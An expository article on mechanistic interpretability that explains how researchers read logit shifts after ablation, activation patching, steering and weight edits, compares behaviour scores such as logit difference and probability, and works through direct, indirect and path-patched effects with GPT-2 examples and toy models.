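# Logit shifts before and after a targeted intervention as evidence for where a language model controls a behaviour

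## What is compared before and after an intervention?

Given a stretch of text, a language model scores every possible next piece of text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks like these, often change one part of a model and record how the scores for some behaviour shift. When the scores shift a lot, they tend to conclude that the part they changed controls the behaviour. But changing a part that the model does not ordinarily use for the behaviour can produce the same shift.

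### How a model turns text into logits

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At the last token the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so one logit gives little information on its own. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of their tokens' probabilities: p(i)/p(j) = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ).

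Most current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer adds to this vector twice. The attention heads add to it first, using information from other positions. Each head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at that position and earlier ones, converts the matches into weights, and adds a weighted mix of value vectors from those positions to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (a neuron), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

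Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the outcome as a sum. If h₀ is the starting vector, the final residual stream is

h = h₀ + (the outputs of all attention heads) + (the outputs of all MLPs)

and the logits are z = U · norm(h), where norm is a rescaling step called layer normalisation and U, the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Since every part adds to the same sum, researchers can ask what any single part contributed. The parts are not independent, though. A head in layer 9 reads a stream that already contains what layer 3 added, so a change in layer 3 can reach the logits directly, through its own term in the sum, or indirectly, by altering what layer 9 adds.

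### One prompt, two runs

Take the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses as his worked example. The natural next word is "Mary". The behaviour is naming Mary, and the behaviour score B is a logit difference:

B = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

Other scores could measure the same behaviour, and the choice affects the result. This one is convenient because it cancels out anything that raises both names equally, such as computation that makes any name more likely to come next.

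The prompt belongs to a task called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task to study GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was higher in 99.3% of the sentences. A gap of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, because much of the rest went to words other than the two names. A demonstration from TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, uses a nearly identical prompt in which John gives a bottle of milk. There, "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%. *Reading Task Failure Off the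 Activations* (2026) still uses the task and GPT-2 Small, partly because the right answer is a single token and success is easy to score.

To make a single comparison, the researcher runs the model on the prompt and records B. She then picks a site, say one attention head at the last token position, and runs the model on the same prompt again, but overwrites the head's output with something else. The computation is the same as in the first run up to that head, then continues from the altered stream. She records B again and subtracts the first value from the second. If B was 3.4 in the first run and 1.1 in the second (invented numbers), the shift is −2.3, and Mary has gone from about 30 times as probable as John to about 3 times.

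In symbols, let M be the unmodified model, x the prompt, s the site, and M[s ← a] the same model with the value a forced on it at s. Then

ΔB(x) = B(M[s ← a], x) − B(M, x)

and over a set of N prompts the usual figure is the mean, (1/N) Σ ΔB(xₙ).

One reason to average over prompts is that the score depends partly on which names are used. "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and Nanda estimates that a fixed bias in GPT-2 Small raises its logit by about 1 relative to "Mary", roughly a third of the total difference on such prompts. This bias cancels in ΔB because it is present in both runs, but it remains in B and so distorts a statement like "the ablation removed half of the score". Averaging over pairs of prompts with the roles of the two names swapped, and scoring the correct name minus the other each time, removes the bias. However, a site that raises B by 2 on half of the prompts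 and lowers it by 2 on the other half has a mean shift of zero, so the average can hide its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also point out that such experiments don't support claims about the model's behaviour outside the distribution of prompts tested.

The value a can come from several places, and researchers sort interventions accordingly:

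- Ablation overwrites a part's output with zero, with its average, or with its value from an unrelated prompt.
- Activation patching overwrites an activation with the one that the same site had in a run on another, carefully chosen prompt.
- Steering adds a vector to the activations at the site, usually one that researchers associate with some concept, as *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) describes it.
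- A weight edit changes the model's parameters, so that the alteration is present on every prompt from then on.

The formula also covers weight edits if M[s ← a] denotes the model with new weights at s. Each family of interventions tests something different, even when the shifts are the same size.

Nanda pairs the running prompt with a second one in which Mary gives the bag, so the right answer becomes "John" and B starts out negative. He runs the model on the second prompt, copies in the residual stream from the original at one layer and one position, and measures how far B moves back towards "Mary". He repeats this for every layer and position to produce a map. In the early layers, the large shifts come from patching the third name, which is the giver's and the only word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token, where it stays up to the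 output. Nanda takes the map to show only where in the network the information about the giver's name is, not what the model computes with it. It also can't show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because both prompts call for one.

### What "controlled here" can mean

If a patch or an ablation at some site produces a large ΔB, a researcher may say that the behaviour "is controlled here". This claim may mean any of four things, and papers do not always make clear which.

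A *write site* is a site whose output directly raises or lowers the behaviour score. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found a few heads in the late layers that attend to "Mary", the name of the person John is giving something to in the prompt, and copy it to the output. They called these Name Mover heads. Their contribution to the final residual stream raises the logit of "Mary".

A *mediator* is a site that the model's ordinary computation of the behaviour passes through. The Name Mover heads are both mediators and write sites. The S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 are mediators that work almost entirely through other heads. They alter the queries of the Name Mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and therefore copy "Mary". When Wang and colleagues replaced what the S-Inhibition heads send to those queries, the Name Mover heads attended more to "John" and the logit difference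 fell. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching cannot distinguish a part that acts only through a later part from one that acts on the output directly while a later part boosts or dampens it. Separating the two requires patching individual connections.

A *steerable site* is one where some intervention can change the behaviour, whether or not the model normally uses the site for it. Calling a site steerable is the weakest of the four claims. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, in which a chat model declines a request. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that moves a model towards or away from refusing, but this does not establish that the direction is the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

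The last meaning is the *place in the weights where the information is stored*. Activations exist only while the model processes a prompt, whereas weights persist. The question of storage comes up most naturally with facts. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the answer isn't in the prompt, so it must come from what the model learned in training. In the running example, the name "Mary" is in the prompt, and the weights hold the procedure for picking it out. A point in the residual stream can be a mediator without storing anything in this sense, because it has no weights of its own.

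A made-up model with three parts shows how these can differ. Part D, the detector, compares the names and outputs +1 if John is the repeated name and −1 if Mary is. Its weights hold everything the model has learned about spotting repetition. Part W, the writer, multiplies D's output by 3 and adds the result to B. Part Q also adds its output to B, but that output is always 0 on sentences of this kind. On the running prompt, B = 3 + 0 = 3.

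| Part | ΔB when its output is set to 0 | ΔB when 4 is subtracted from its output | Write site | Mediator | Steerable site | Stores the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −3 | −12 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| W | −3 | −4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Q | 0 | −4 | no | no | yes | no |

Subtracting 4 from either W or Q takes B from 3 to −1, and the model names John. Steering alone therefore cannot distinguish W, which contributes to the behaviour, from Q, which does not. Ablation alone shows that Q does not contribute, but it cannot distinguish D from W. Neither column shows where the rule is. A researcher could even edit W's weights to multiply by −3, see the model name John, and believe that she had changed the stored rule, although D would still detect repetition exactly as before.

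*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many separate directions called features. According to the review, a feature may predict sentiment, allow someone to steer it, or mediate the model's own decision about it, and each of these claims needs its own test.

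Predicting a behaviour is not control in any of the four senses. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a trained readout could predict fairly well how settled an agent's choice of action was from the activations over its last reasoning tokens (a rank correlation of 0.77 on held-out data). Yet adding a direction associated with a particular action at that site produced the action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same size. The site might still be steerable, because the experiments covered only certain layers and directions, and there was no direction known to work on that model against which to check the method. But the result shows that finding information at a site is a poor guide to whether a given intervention there will change the behaviour.

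### The inference in steps

Written out in full, the argument from a large shift to a controlling site needs more premises than researchers usually state:

1. An intervention at site s produces a large ΔB on the tested prompts.
2. B stands for the behaviour, so the behaviour has changed and not merely a number.
3. The shift comes from the particular thing that the intervention changed at s. A disturbance of the same size and kind at another site, or in another direction, would not have produced it.
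4. The intervention acted through a route that the unmodified model uses for this behaviour.
5. No other site or route accounts for the behaviour equally well.
6. The same holds on prompts outside the tested set.
7. Therefore the behaviour is controlled at s.

Only step 1 measures ΔB. Steps 1 to 3 are enough to claim that s is a steerable site on the tested prompts. Calling s a mediator also requires step 4, and calling it *the* place where the model controls the behaviour requires step 5 as well. The remaining two meanings require evidence beyond ΔB. Calling s a write site requires measuring the share of the shift that reaches the logits directly, and a claim about storage requires evidence about the weights. People also infer from a small ΔB that s plays no part, and that inference has its own weaknesses.

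Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. When an experiment induces refusal by changing activations, they accept the conclusion "Intervening here changes refusal under tested conditions", but not that the experiment has found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

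Some evidence suggests that papers often leave the middle steps unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions under which its evidence would single out one causal explanation. The papers tended instead to present measures of success, such as ablation effects, as causal support in themselves. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, so the count is weak evidence of how common the omission is across the field. A check on 30 papers with two human coders found a similar pattern, although some of the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

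## Which output score should stand for the behaviour?

The second premise of that argument is that B stands for the behaviour. Whether this is true depends on how the researcher computes B. The same intervention on the same prompt can have a large effect on one score and a negligible effect on another.

### Six scores and what they leave out

In the table, t is the target token, which shows the behaviour, and r is a rival token chosen for comparison. T and R are sets of target and rival tokens, respectively.

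| Score | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single logit | z_t | Whether the other logits moved as well |
| Logit difference | z_t − z_r | All other tokens, and which of the two logits moved |
| Log-probability | log p(t) = z_t − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | Whether the target rose or its competitors fell; it also flattens out as p(t) nears 1 |
| Probability | p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | Most changes that start near 0 or 1 |
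| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which z_t is the highest logit | Any change that leaves the top token in place |
| Log-sum-exp margin | log Σ exp(zᵢ) over T − log Σ exp(zᵢ) over R | Answers that open with a token on neither list |

Suppose an intervention raises B, the logit difference between the target and the rival, by 2. If these were the only two tokens, the target's probability would be 1 / (1 + exp(−B)). Moving B from −6 to −4 raises this probability from about 0.2% to 1.8%, a gain of about 1.5 percentage points. Moving B from −1 to +1 raises it from 27% to 73%, a gain of about 46 points. Accuracy changes only in the second case, where the answer flips from wrong to right.

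Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because a given addition to the residual stream changes it by roughly the same amount whatever the other parts of the model have done. The effect on the probability depends heavily on what the probability was before the addition. They patched GPT-2 Medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plotted several scores by layer. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference appeared as a jump in probability. The rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15 and barely changed at other layers. Probabilities are useful for judging what users will see, but they are a poor guide to how much each part of the model contributed.

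If the intervention adds 2 to every logit in the vocabulary, no probability changes. The single logit rises by 2, while the other five scores in the table stay the same. Parts of a model seldom raise every logit equally, but some raise many at once, and scoring by a single logit then makes them look responsible for the behaviour. Shifting the logits so that their mean is zero, which TransformerLens does by default, reduces the problem.

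The logit difference can rise even when an intervention does not support the target. Suppose the target has a logit of 3, the rival and a third token each have 5, and all other tokens are negligible. An intervention lowers the target by 1 and the rival by 3. The logit difference rises from −2 to 0, but the target's probability falls from 6.3% to 4.5%, while the third token's rises to 91%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can easily happen when a researcher patches into a run that strongly favours the rival, because almost any damage to the model will lower the rival's high logit. They advise checking the two logits separately.

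### Probability and logit difference in GPT-2

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed that the choice of score could change a finding about where a model recalls facts. They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They corrupted the subject of a prompt by swapping in another subject or adding random noise to the vectors that encode it. Then they restored the original outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at one token position and measured how far the right answer recovered. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens.

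| Corruption | Last token ÷ middle tokens, by probability | Last token ÷ middle tokens, by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject swapped in | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the two scores rank the positions in opposite orders. With a swapped subject, both put the last token ahead, by a large margin in probability and a slight one in logit difference. Earlier work used noise and probability and concluded that the model processes the fact at the subject's last token. These ratios don't establish which ranking is correct, because nobody had an independent record of where GPT-2 XL recalls facts.

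The case against probability is clearer in GPT-2 Small, where Wang and colleagues had already found two heads, the Negative Name Movers, that lower the logit of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by changing the repeated name, which left the originally correct name with an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower that probability by 0.03 at most, whereas logits have no such lower limit. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. For negative effects, this meant below −0.027. They detected both heads using the logit difference but missed one using probability, because its effect was only −0.022. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both heads using probability. They recommended the logit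 difference and advised against probability.

### When several tokens show the behaviour

Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses the logit difference, often in an adapted form. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses it almost unchanged, subtracting the logit of a full stop from the logit of an opening square bracket to measure whether a model is about to cite a source.

Other behaviours have more than one natural rival. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies models that state their confidence in one of ten classes, such as "Highly likely". Its score is the logit of the class the model originally chose minus the mean logit of the other nine. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) used four-option questions and subtracted the mean logit change over all four options from the change in the correct option's logit. Because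 that mean includes the correct option, the result is three-quarters of what subtracting the mean of the other three would give, so the size of a shift depends on which definition a paper uses.

Poonia and Jain chose a relative score to catch parts of the model that help the correct answer by pushing the wrong ones down. Heimersheim and Nanda flag this same pattern as a possible false positive. The score is the same whether suppressing wrong answers is how the model gets the question right or a side effect of damage. Poonia and Jain therefore supplement the score with a discrete check, recording whether the correct option becomes the highest of the four. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* also adds a discrete check to its relative score, reporting how often the top first token changes.

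Probability is also still used as a score. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a probability difference, p(t) − p(r), alongside the logit difference, partly because other tokens can absorb much of the probability without affecting the logit difference. When a task has many acceptable answers, it sums their probabilities. For "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", the score is the total probability of all endings above 45 minus the total for the rest.

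Zhang and Nanda had used logits on the same task, subtracting the sum of the logits for earlier years from the sum for later years. This score loses the main advantage of a logit difference, because it can change when the probabilities do not. There are 54 two-digit endings above 45 and 45 below it, so adding 1 to every logit raises the score by 9. The log-sum-exp margin avoids this, because adding 1 to every logit raises both of its terms by 1. The margin equals the logarithm of the ratio of the total probability of the tokens in T to that of the tokens in R. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) uses it to compare tokens that typically open a refusal with tokens that typically open a compliant answer. The researcher still has to choose the lists, and the most likely openings on each list largely determine the result.

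### Scores as a fraction of a gap

A shift of 1 means more if B started at 2 than if it started at 10, so many papers divide the shift by a reference amount. In activation patching, researchers usually call the original prompt clean and the altered one corrupted. If they copy an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, the fraction of the gap recovered is

R = (B_patched − B_corrupted) / (B_clean − B_corrupted)

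R is 0 if the patch changed nothing and 1 if it restored the clean score. For interventions that weaken a behaviour, a common alternative is the fractional logit-difference decrease:

F = (B_before − B_after) / B_before = −ΔB / B_before

F is 1 if the model no longer favours either token. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for reward models (models that score answers rather than write them), also divides the effects it measures by the original difference, so 1 means the preference is gone.

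A value of 1 therefore means different things on the two scales. Suppose B is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and copying one activation from the corrupted run into the clean run brings B to 0. The fractional decrease is 1, even though B has moved only half of the distance to its corrupted value.

Small denominators can inflate R. Suppose that in one pair of prompts the gap between clean and corrupted is 6 and the patch moves B by 0.6, so R = 0.1. In another pair the gap is only 0.1 and the patch moves B by 0.3, so R = 3. The mean of the two R values is 1.55, which makes it look as if the patch more than restores the behaviour. Dividing the mean shift by the mean gap gives 0.15. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides the means, which keeps one nearly tied prompt from dominating. Zhang and Nanda found a case of inflation in arithmetic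 experiments on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. An earlier team's measure divided the gain in the correct answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. That probability was usually tiny, and the measure produced an extremely pronounced peak.

Some papers filter their prompts instead. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) dropped pairs with small denominators and kept 229 of 256 on one task. *How Do LLMs Cite?* uses only examples on which the model has clear and opposite preferences in the clean and corrupted runs. Filtering stabilises the ratio, but the result applies only to prompts on which the model had a clear preference. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models that take images as input read bar charts, reports that no sample had a gap below 0.000001. That rules out division by zero but does little to prevent inflated ratios,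 since dividing by a gap of 0.01 multiplies a shift by 100.

Values above 1 can be valid. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a researcher who restores the parts that help a behaviour and leaves out those that hurt it can recover more than 100% of the original performance. This can make an incomplete account of the mechanism look complete. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* divides by the gain from one particular strong patch, and other interventions can exceed that gain. Readers need to know what 1 stands for to interpret a score of 0.8 or 1.2.

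The same kind of fraction can also describe scores that don't come from the output. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words into fragments and measured how closely the model's late internal vector matched the one it computes for the unbroken word. Patching the attention output of one early layer closed 53% of the gap between a badly and a well reconstructed word. This similarity score tracks behaviour well, though not perfectly. The split word led to the same top next-token prediction as the whole word 78% of the time in the fifth of cases with the highest similarity, against 24% in the lowest fifth.

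### How large a shift counts

Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, call a steered response "effective" if the logit difference moves by at least 0.2 in the intended direction. They acknowledge that nobody has properly established how large a shift must be to change behaviour meaningfully. They chose 0.2 because most interventions that move the score in the right direction move it at least that far. But this reason is based only on the score, so it doesn't show that a shift of 0.2 changes the written answer.

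A shift of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the target against the rival by about 1.22. If these are the only two possible tokens, the shift raises the target's probability by at most about 5 percentage points, and by only about 0.05 percentage points when B starts at −6. The preferred answer changes only if B was within 0.2 of zero. Using 0.2 as the cut-off, Becker and colleagues report that 85.3% of the prompts their method moved in the right direction were also "effective", compared with 75.6% for a baseline. Both percentages could change with a different cut-off. For choices between two answers, a less arbitrary threshold is the shift that would bring B to zero on each prompt, because the preferred answer changes beyond that point.

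A large shift in the logit difference doesn't guarantee useful control. Becker and colleagues found that very strong steering almost always moved the logit difference, even on prompts that had resisted weaker steering, but it often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

### From one token to a whole answer

All six scores in the table use the logits at a single position, while most behaviours of practical interest unfold over many tokens. One partial remedy is to score complete answers. The researcher writes out an answer a₁, a₂, …, feeds it to the model, and adds up the log-probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it:

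S(a) = Σₖ log p(aₖ, given the prompt and a₁ … aₖ₋₁)

The behaviour score is then S(target answer) − S(rival answer). If each answer is one token long, the softmax denominators cancel and the score is the logit difference.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* uses such a score because the numbers on a chart often take several tokens, and two different numbers may begin with the same token. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* also includes the end-of-text marker, so the score also depends on whether the model would stop after the answer. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) compares an entire completion that human annotators preferred with one that they did not. These scores cover more of the answer, but the researcher still supplies the words, and the model might never write either completion unprompted. In a long completion, the shift may also come from words that have little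 to do with the behaviour.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers mostly test steering on multiple-choice questions, and calls for measures that go beyond logit differences. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) argues that in real use, steering has to work over a whole response rather than one answer letter. It also tests steering on free-text responses, with another language model as the judge.

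How well multiple-choice results carry over to free text depends on the behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) applied steering settings from multiple-choice tests to free text. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the results carried over: the mean score was 1.35 when steering against it, 2.29 with no steering and 2.77 when steering towards it. For hallucination, the score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so the direction of steering, which had mattered on multiple-choice questions, made little difference in free text. In 12 of 288 sets of matched responses, at least one response had not ended by the 4,096-token limit, a failure that a test reading only one answer letter can't detect.

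*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) offers less discouraging evidence. It compared several ways of constructing a steering vector. The method that did best on multiple-choice questions, taking the difference between two average activations, also did best on most datasets when GPT-4 rated free-text answers from 1 to 10. But this only compares the methods with each other, and a method can keep its rank even if its effect on some behaviour largely disappears in free text.

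An intervention can also change free text in ways that researchers did not plan to measure. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) steered the tense and aspect of verbs, and sometimes the topic of the sentence changed too. Among successfully steered outputs, similarity in meaning to the unsteered text averaged 0.56 when the model wrote a sentence freely, compared with 0.69 and 0.77 on two tasks where examples in the prompt constrained it. The paper's four main measures did not capture these changes of content. A score can also shift clearly while the text changes little. Foo and Lee found that similar shifts in a first-token margin accompanied very different written behaviour from one model to another.

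## How is a logit shift divided among the model's parts?

Every part of a transformer adds its output to the same residual stream, so researchers can break a shift in the whole model's behaviour score into terms, one for each part. Each term measures what its part adds to the final sum, which can be very different from the effect of removing that part.

### Direct logit attribution

Let x_c be the vector that part c adds to the residual stream at the last token position, counting the starting vector as a part. Let u be the target token's row of the unembedding matrix minus the rival's row. If the model had no final normalisation, the logit difference would be

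B = u · h = Σ_c u · x_c

Researchers call the calculation of these terms direct logit attribution. For example, suppose the stream had only two dimensions and u = (2, −1). A head that writes (1, −1) contributes 2 + 1 = 3. A head that writes the much longer vector (2, 4) contributes 4 − 4 = 0, because its output favours neither token. An MLP's term is itself the sum of its neurons' terms.

Real models normalise the stream before the unembedding. LayerNorm, the kind in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation s, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that researchers can fold all of this into neighbouring weights except the division. If u absorbs the mean subtraction and the gain, then

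B = (1/s) Σ_c u · x_c + b

The constant b comes from the learned bias of the final LayerNorm, plus any bias in the unembedding, so it belongs to no head or MLP. GPT-2 Small's fixed bias towards "John" is part of b. Biases inside the heads and MLPs are part of the outputs x_c instead. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which has no mean subtraction and no learned bias.

Centring the logits, by subtracting their mean from each one, doesn't change the difference between any two. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) centred the logits when they measured how much each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model raised a single logit, that of the model's most likely next token.

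### Subtracting one sum from the other

After an intervention, the parts write x′_c and the final scale is s′. Subtracting the first sum from the second gives

ΔB = Σ_c u · (x′_c − x_c)/s + (1/s′ − 1/s) Σ_c u · x′_c

The first sum contains each part's own change, measured at the original scale. The second is the rescaling term, which arises because the intervention changed the size of the whole stream, so the final normalisation divides everything by a different number. The constant b cancels. For steering, the added vector counts as one more part, with an output of zero before the intervention.

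A made-up model with three parts illustrates how the shift is divided. Head A writes +3 towards the target, an MLP called M writes +1, and a later head L writes −1. The scale s is 1 and b is 0. The researcher then sets A's output to zero. L takes A's output as input, so L's output changes too.

| Part | Contribution before | Contribution with A removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 0 | −3 |
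| M | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| L | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Suppose removing A also shortens the stream, so that s′ is 0.9. The final score is now 2/0.9, or about 2.22, and the shift is −0.78 instead of −1. The changes in A and L are still −3 and +2 at the original scale. The remaining +0.22 is the rescaling term, 2 × (1/0.9 − 1). It comes from dividing by a smaller number, not from any part writing more towards the target.

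The split depends on the scale used to measure the changes. Using the new scale would be equally valid, and would make A's share −3.33, L's +2.22 and the rescaling term +0.33, with the same total of −0.78. Papers that compare parts across interventions therefore need to state which scale they used.

Baroni and colleagues measured how much the normalisation scale matters in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For every attention head, they removed the head's output from the final residual stream, normalised the result again and recorded the exact change in the correct token's logit. They then compared this change with direct logit attribution at the original scale. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the exact effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They also fine-tuned a version of the model in which a fixed number replaces the standard deviation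 in each LayerNorm. The discrepancy in that version was zero, as it must be when removing a head cannot change the scale.

The 49% figure is for single logits and may not carry over to logit differences. The rescaling term equals (B′ − b)(1 − s′/s), where B′ is the score after the intervention, so it shrinks with the score. If two tokens both have high logits and nearly tie, a change of scale can move each logit a lot but barely change their difference.

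Other comparisons found smaller problems. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) applied both approaches to important neurons in one late MLP, using prompts that ask for the end year of a span. The results differed only in magnitude, so a fixed scale would not have changed which tokens those neurons appeared to favour. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined how later parts respond to an ablation on a true-or-false task, and attributed at most 4.5% of the response they checked to renormalisation.

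### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the toy model at a fixed scale, removing A lowers the score by only 1, although A contributed 3. McGrath and colleagues distinguish these numbers using three definitions from causal inference.

The *total effect* is the shift when a site takes its new value and every later part recomputes its output, which is what an ordinary ablation or patch measures. In the toy it is −1. The *direct effect* is the shift when the site takes its new value but every other part keeps its original output. In the toy it is −3. The *indirect effect* is the shift that travels through other parts. In the toy it is +2, all through L.

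There are two ways to calculate an indirect effect. Poonia and Jain subtract the direct effect from the total effect. McGrath and colleagues define it through a separate run, in which the site keeps its original value while the other parts take the values they have under the ablation. In the toy example, this run gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which is 2 above the original score, and subtraction also gives 2. The two results can differ when the final scale can change, because each run then divides by a different number.

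The direct effect also depends on what replaces the original output. If the researcher swaps in A's output from a prompt on which A writes +0.5, the direct effect is −2.5. The direct effect equals the part's direct logit attribution with the sign reversed only when the replacement is zero and the scale is held fixed.

Direct contributions add up to the score, but total effects may not. If L responds only to A, removing A alone changes the score by −1, removing M alone changes it by −1, and removing L alone changes it by +1. These total effects sum to −1, yet removing all three parts at once changes the score by −3. A is three times as important as M by direct contribution, but equally important by ablation.

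McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in a real model. They calculated both measures for every layer on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. On most prompts and in most layers, the direct contribution was larger than the loss from ablation, because later layers offset some of the damage. McGrath and colleagues had expected the opposite, since ablating a layer removes its own contribution and could also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

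The architecture rules out some direct effects. The model computes the next-token logits from the last token position, so anything computed at an earlier position can affect them only through an attention head. This helps explain a result from Poonia and Jain, who changed the persona in a prompt, for example from "good student" to another kind of student, and patched activations between the two versions. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, MLP layers 1 to 3 had a large total effect. To measure the direct effect, they swapped an MLP's output just before the final normalisation, where the swap could not affect any later MLP or attention head. They found a direct effect only for MLPs near the end of the network. Almost all of the first MLP's total effect came from the token that named the persona. That part of the effect had to be indirect because the token was not the last one.

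### Isolating one route

An indirect effect may combine many routes through the model. Path patching measures one at a time, by changing what a single later part receives from the site. To measure the route from A to L in the toy:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store every part's output.
2. Choose a replacement for A's output, either zero or the value from a second prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again. In L's input only, subtract A's original output and add the replacement. The final sum and all other parts still receive the original.
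4. Record the score.

L now writes +1, while A's +3 stays in the final sum. The score is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the route through L contributes +2. If the researcher instead changes what the final sum receives from A and leaves L's input alone, the score falls by 3. Nanda therefore treats direct logit attribution as a simple case of path patching, with the logits as the receiver.

Path patching can also change a receiving head's query, key or value input alone, as Wang and colleagues did when they studied the S-Inhibition heads. The number of routes to test grows quickly, though. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, which makes 28,512 routes if each receiver's three inputs are patched separately. MLPs, token positions and routes with more than two heads would add to that total.

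Nanda estimated the effects of all the head-to-head routes at once for the indirect object task. One S-Inhibition head, in layer 8, got most of its relevant input through its values, from heads that detect repeated text. It influenced the Name Mover heads through their queries, in line with the mechanism Wang and colleagues described. One of the Name Mover heads also affected the queries of later heads that lower the correct name's logit, which Nanda had not expected. An ordinary ablation of that Name Mover head would combine this route's effect with the head's direct effect in a single number.

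The effects of separate routes also need not add up to the effect of patching them together. If L changed its output only when both A and M were missing from its input, patching both routes would have an effect, but patching either one alone would not.

### Estimating the effects with gradients

Patching sites one by one soon becomes impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, each of which would need its own run. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all of them together:

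ΔB ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂B/∂a

Here a is the original activation at a site and a′ is its replacement. The gradient ∂B/∂a is the rate at which the score B changes with each entry of a. The method takes one run on each prompt to get the activations and one backward pass through the original run to get all the gradients. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000 compared with patching each head at each position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

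The gradient accounts for how later parts respond, so this estimates the total effect rather than just the direct effect. The estimate is exact if the response is linear. In the toy example, suppose L always writes 1 − (2/3)A, where A stands for that head's contribution. Raising A by 1 adds 1 to the score directly and subtracts 2/3 through L, so the gradient is 1/3. Removing A's contribution of 3 therefore gives an estimate of −1, which is correct. Now suppose instead that L stays at −1 while A is above 1 and jumps to +1 once A falls below that. The true total effect is still −1, but L is constant near A = 3, so the gradient there is 1 and the estimate is −3.

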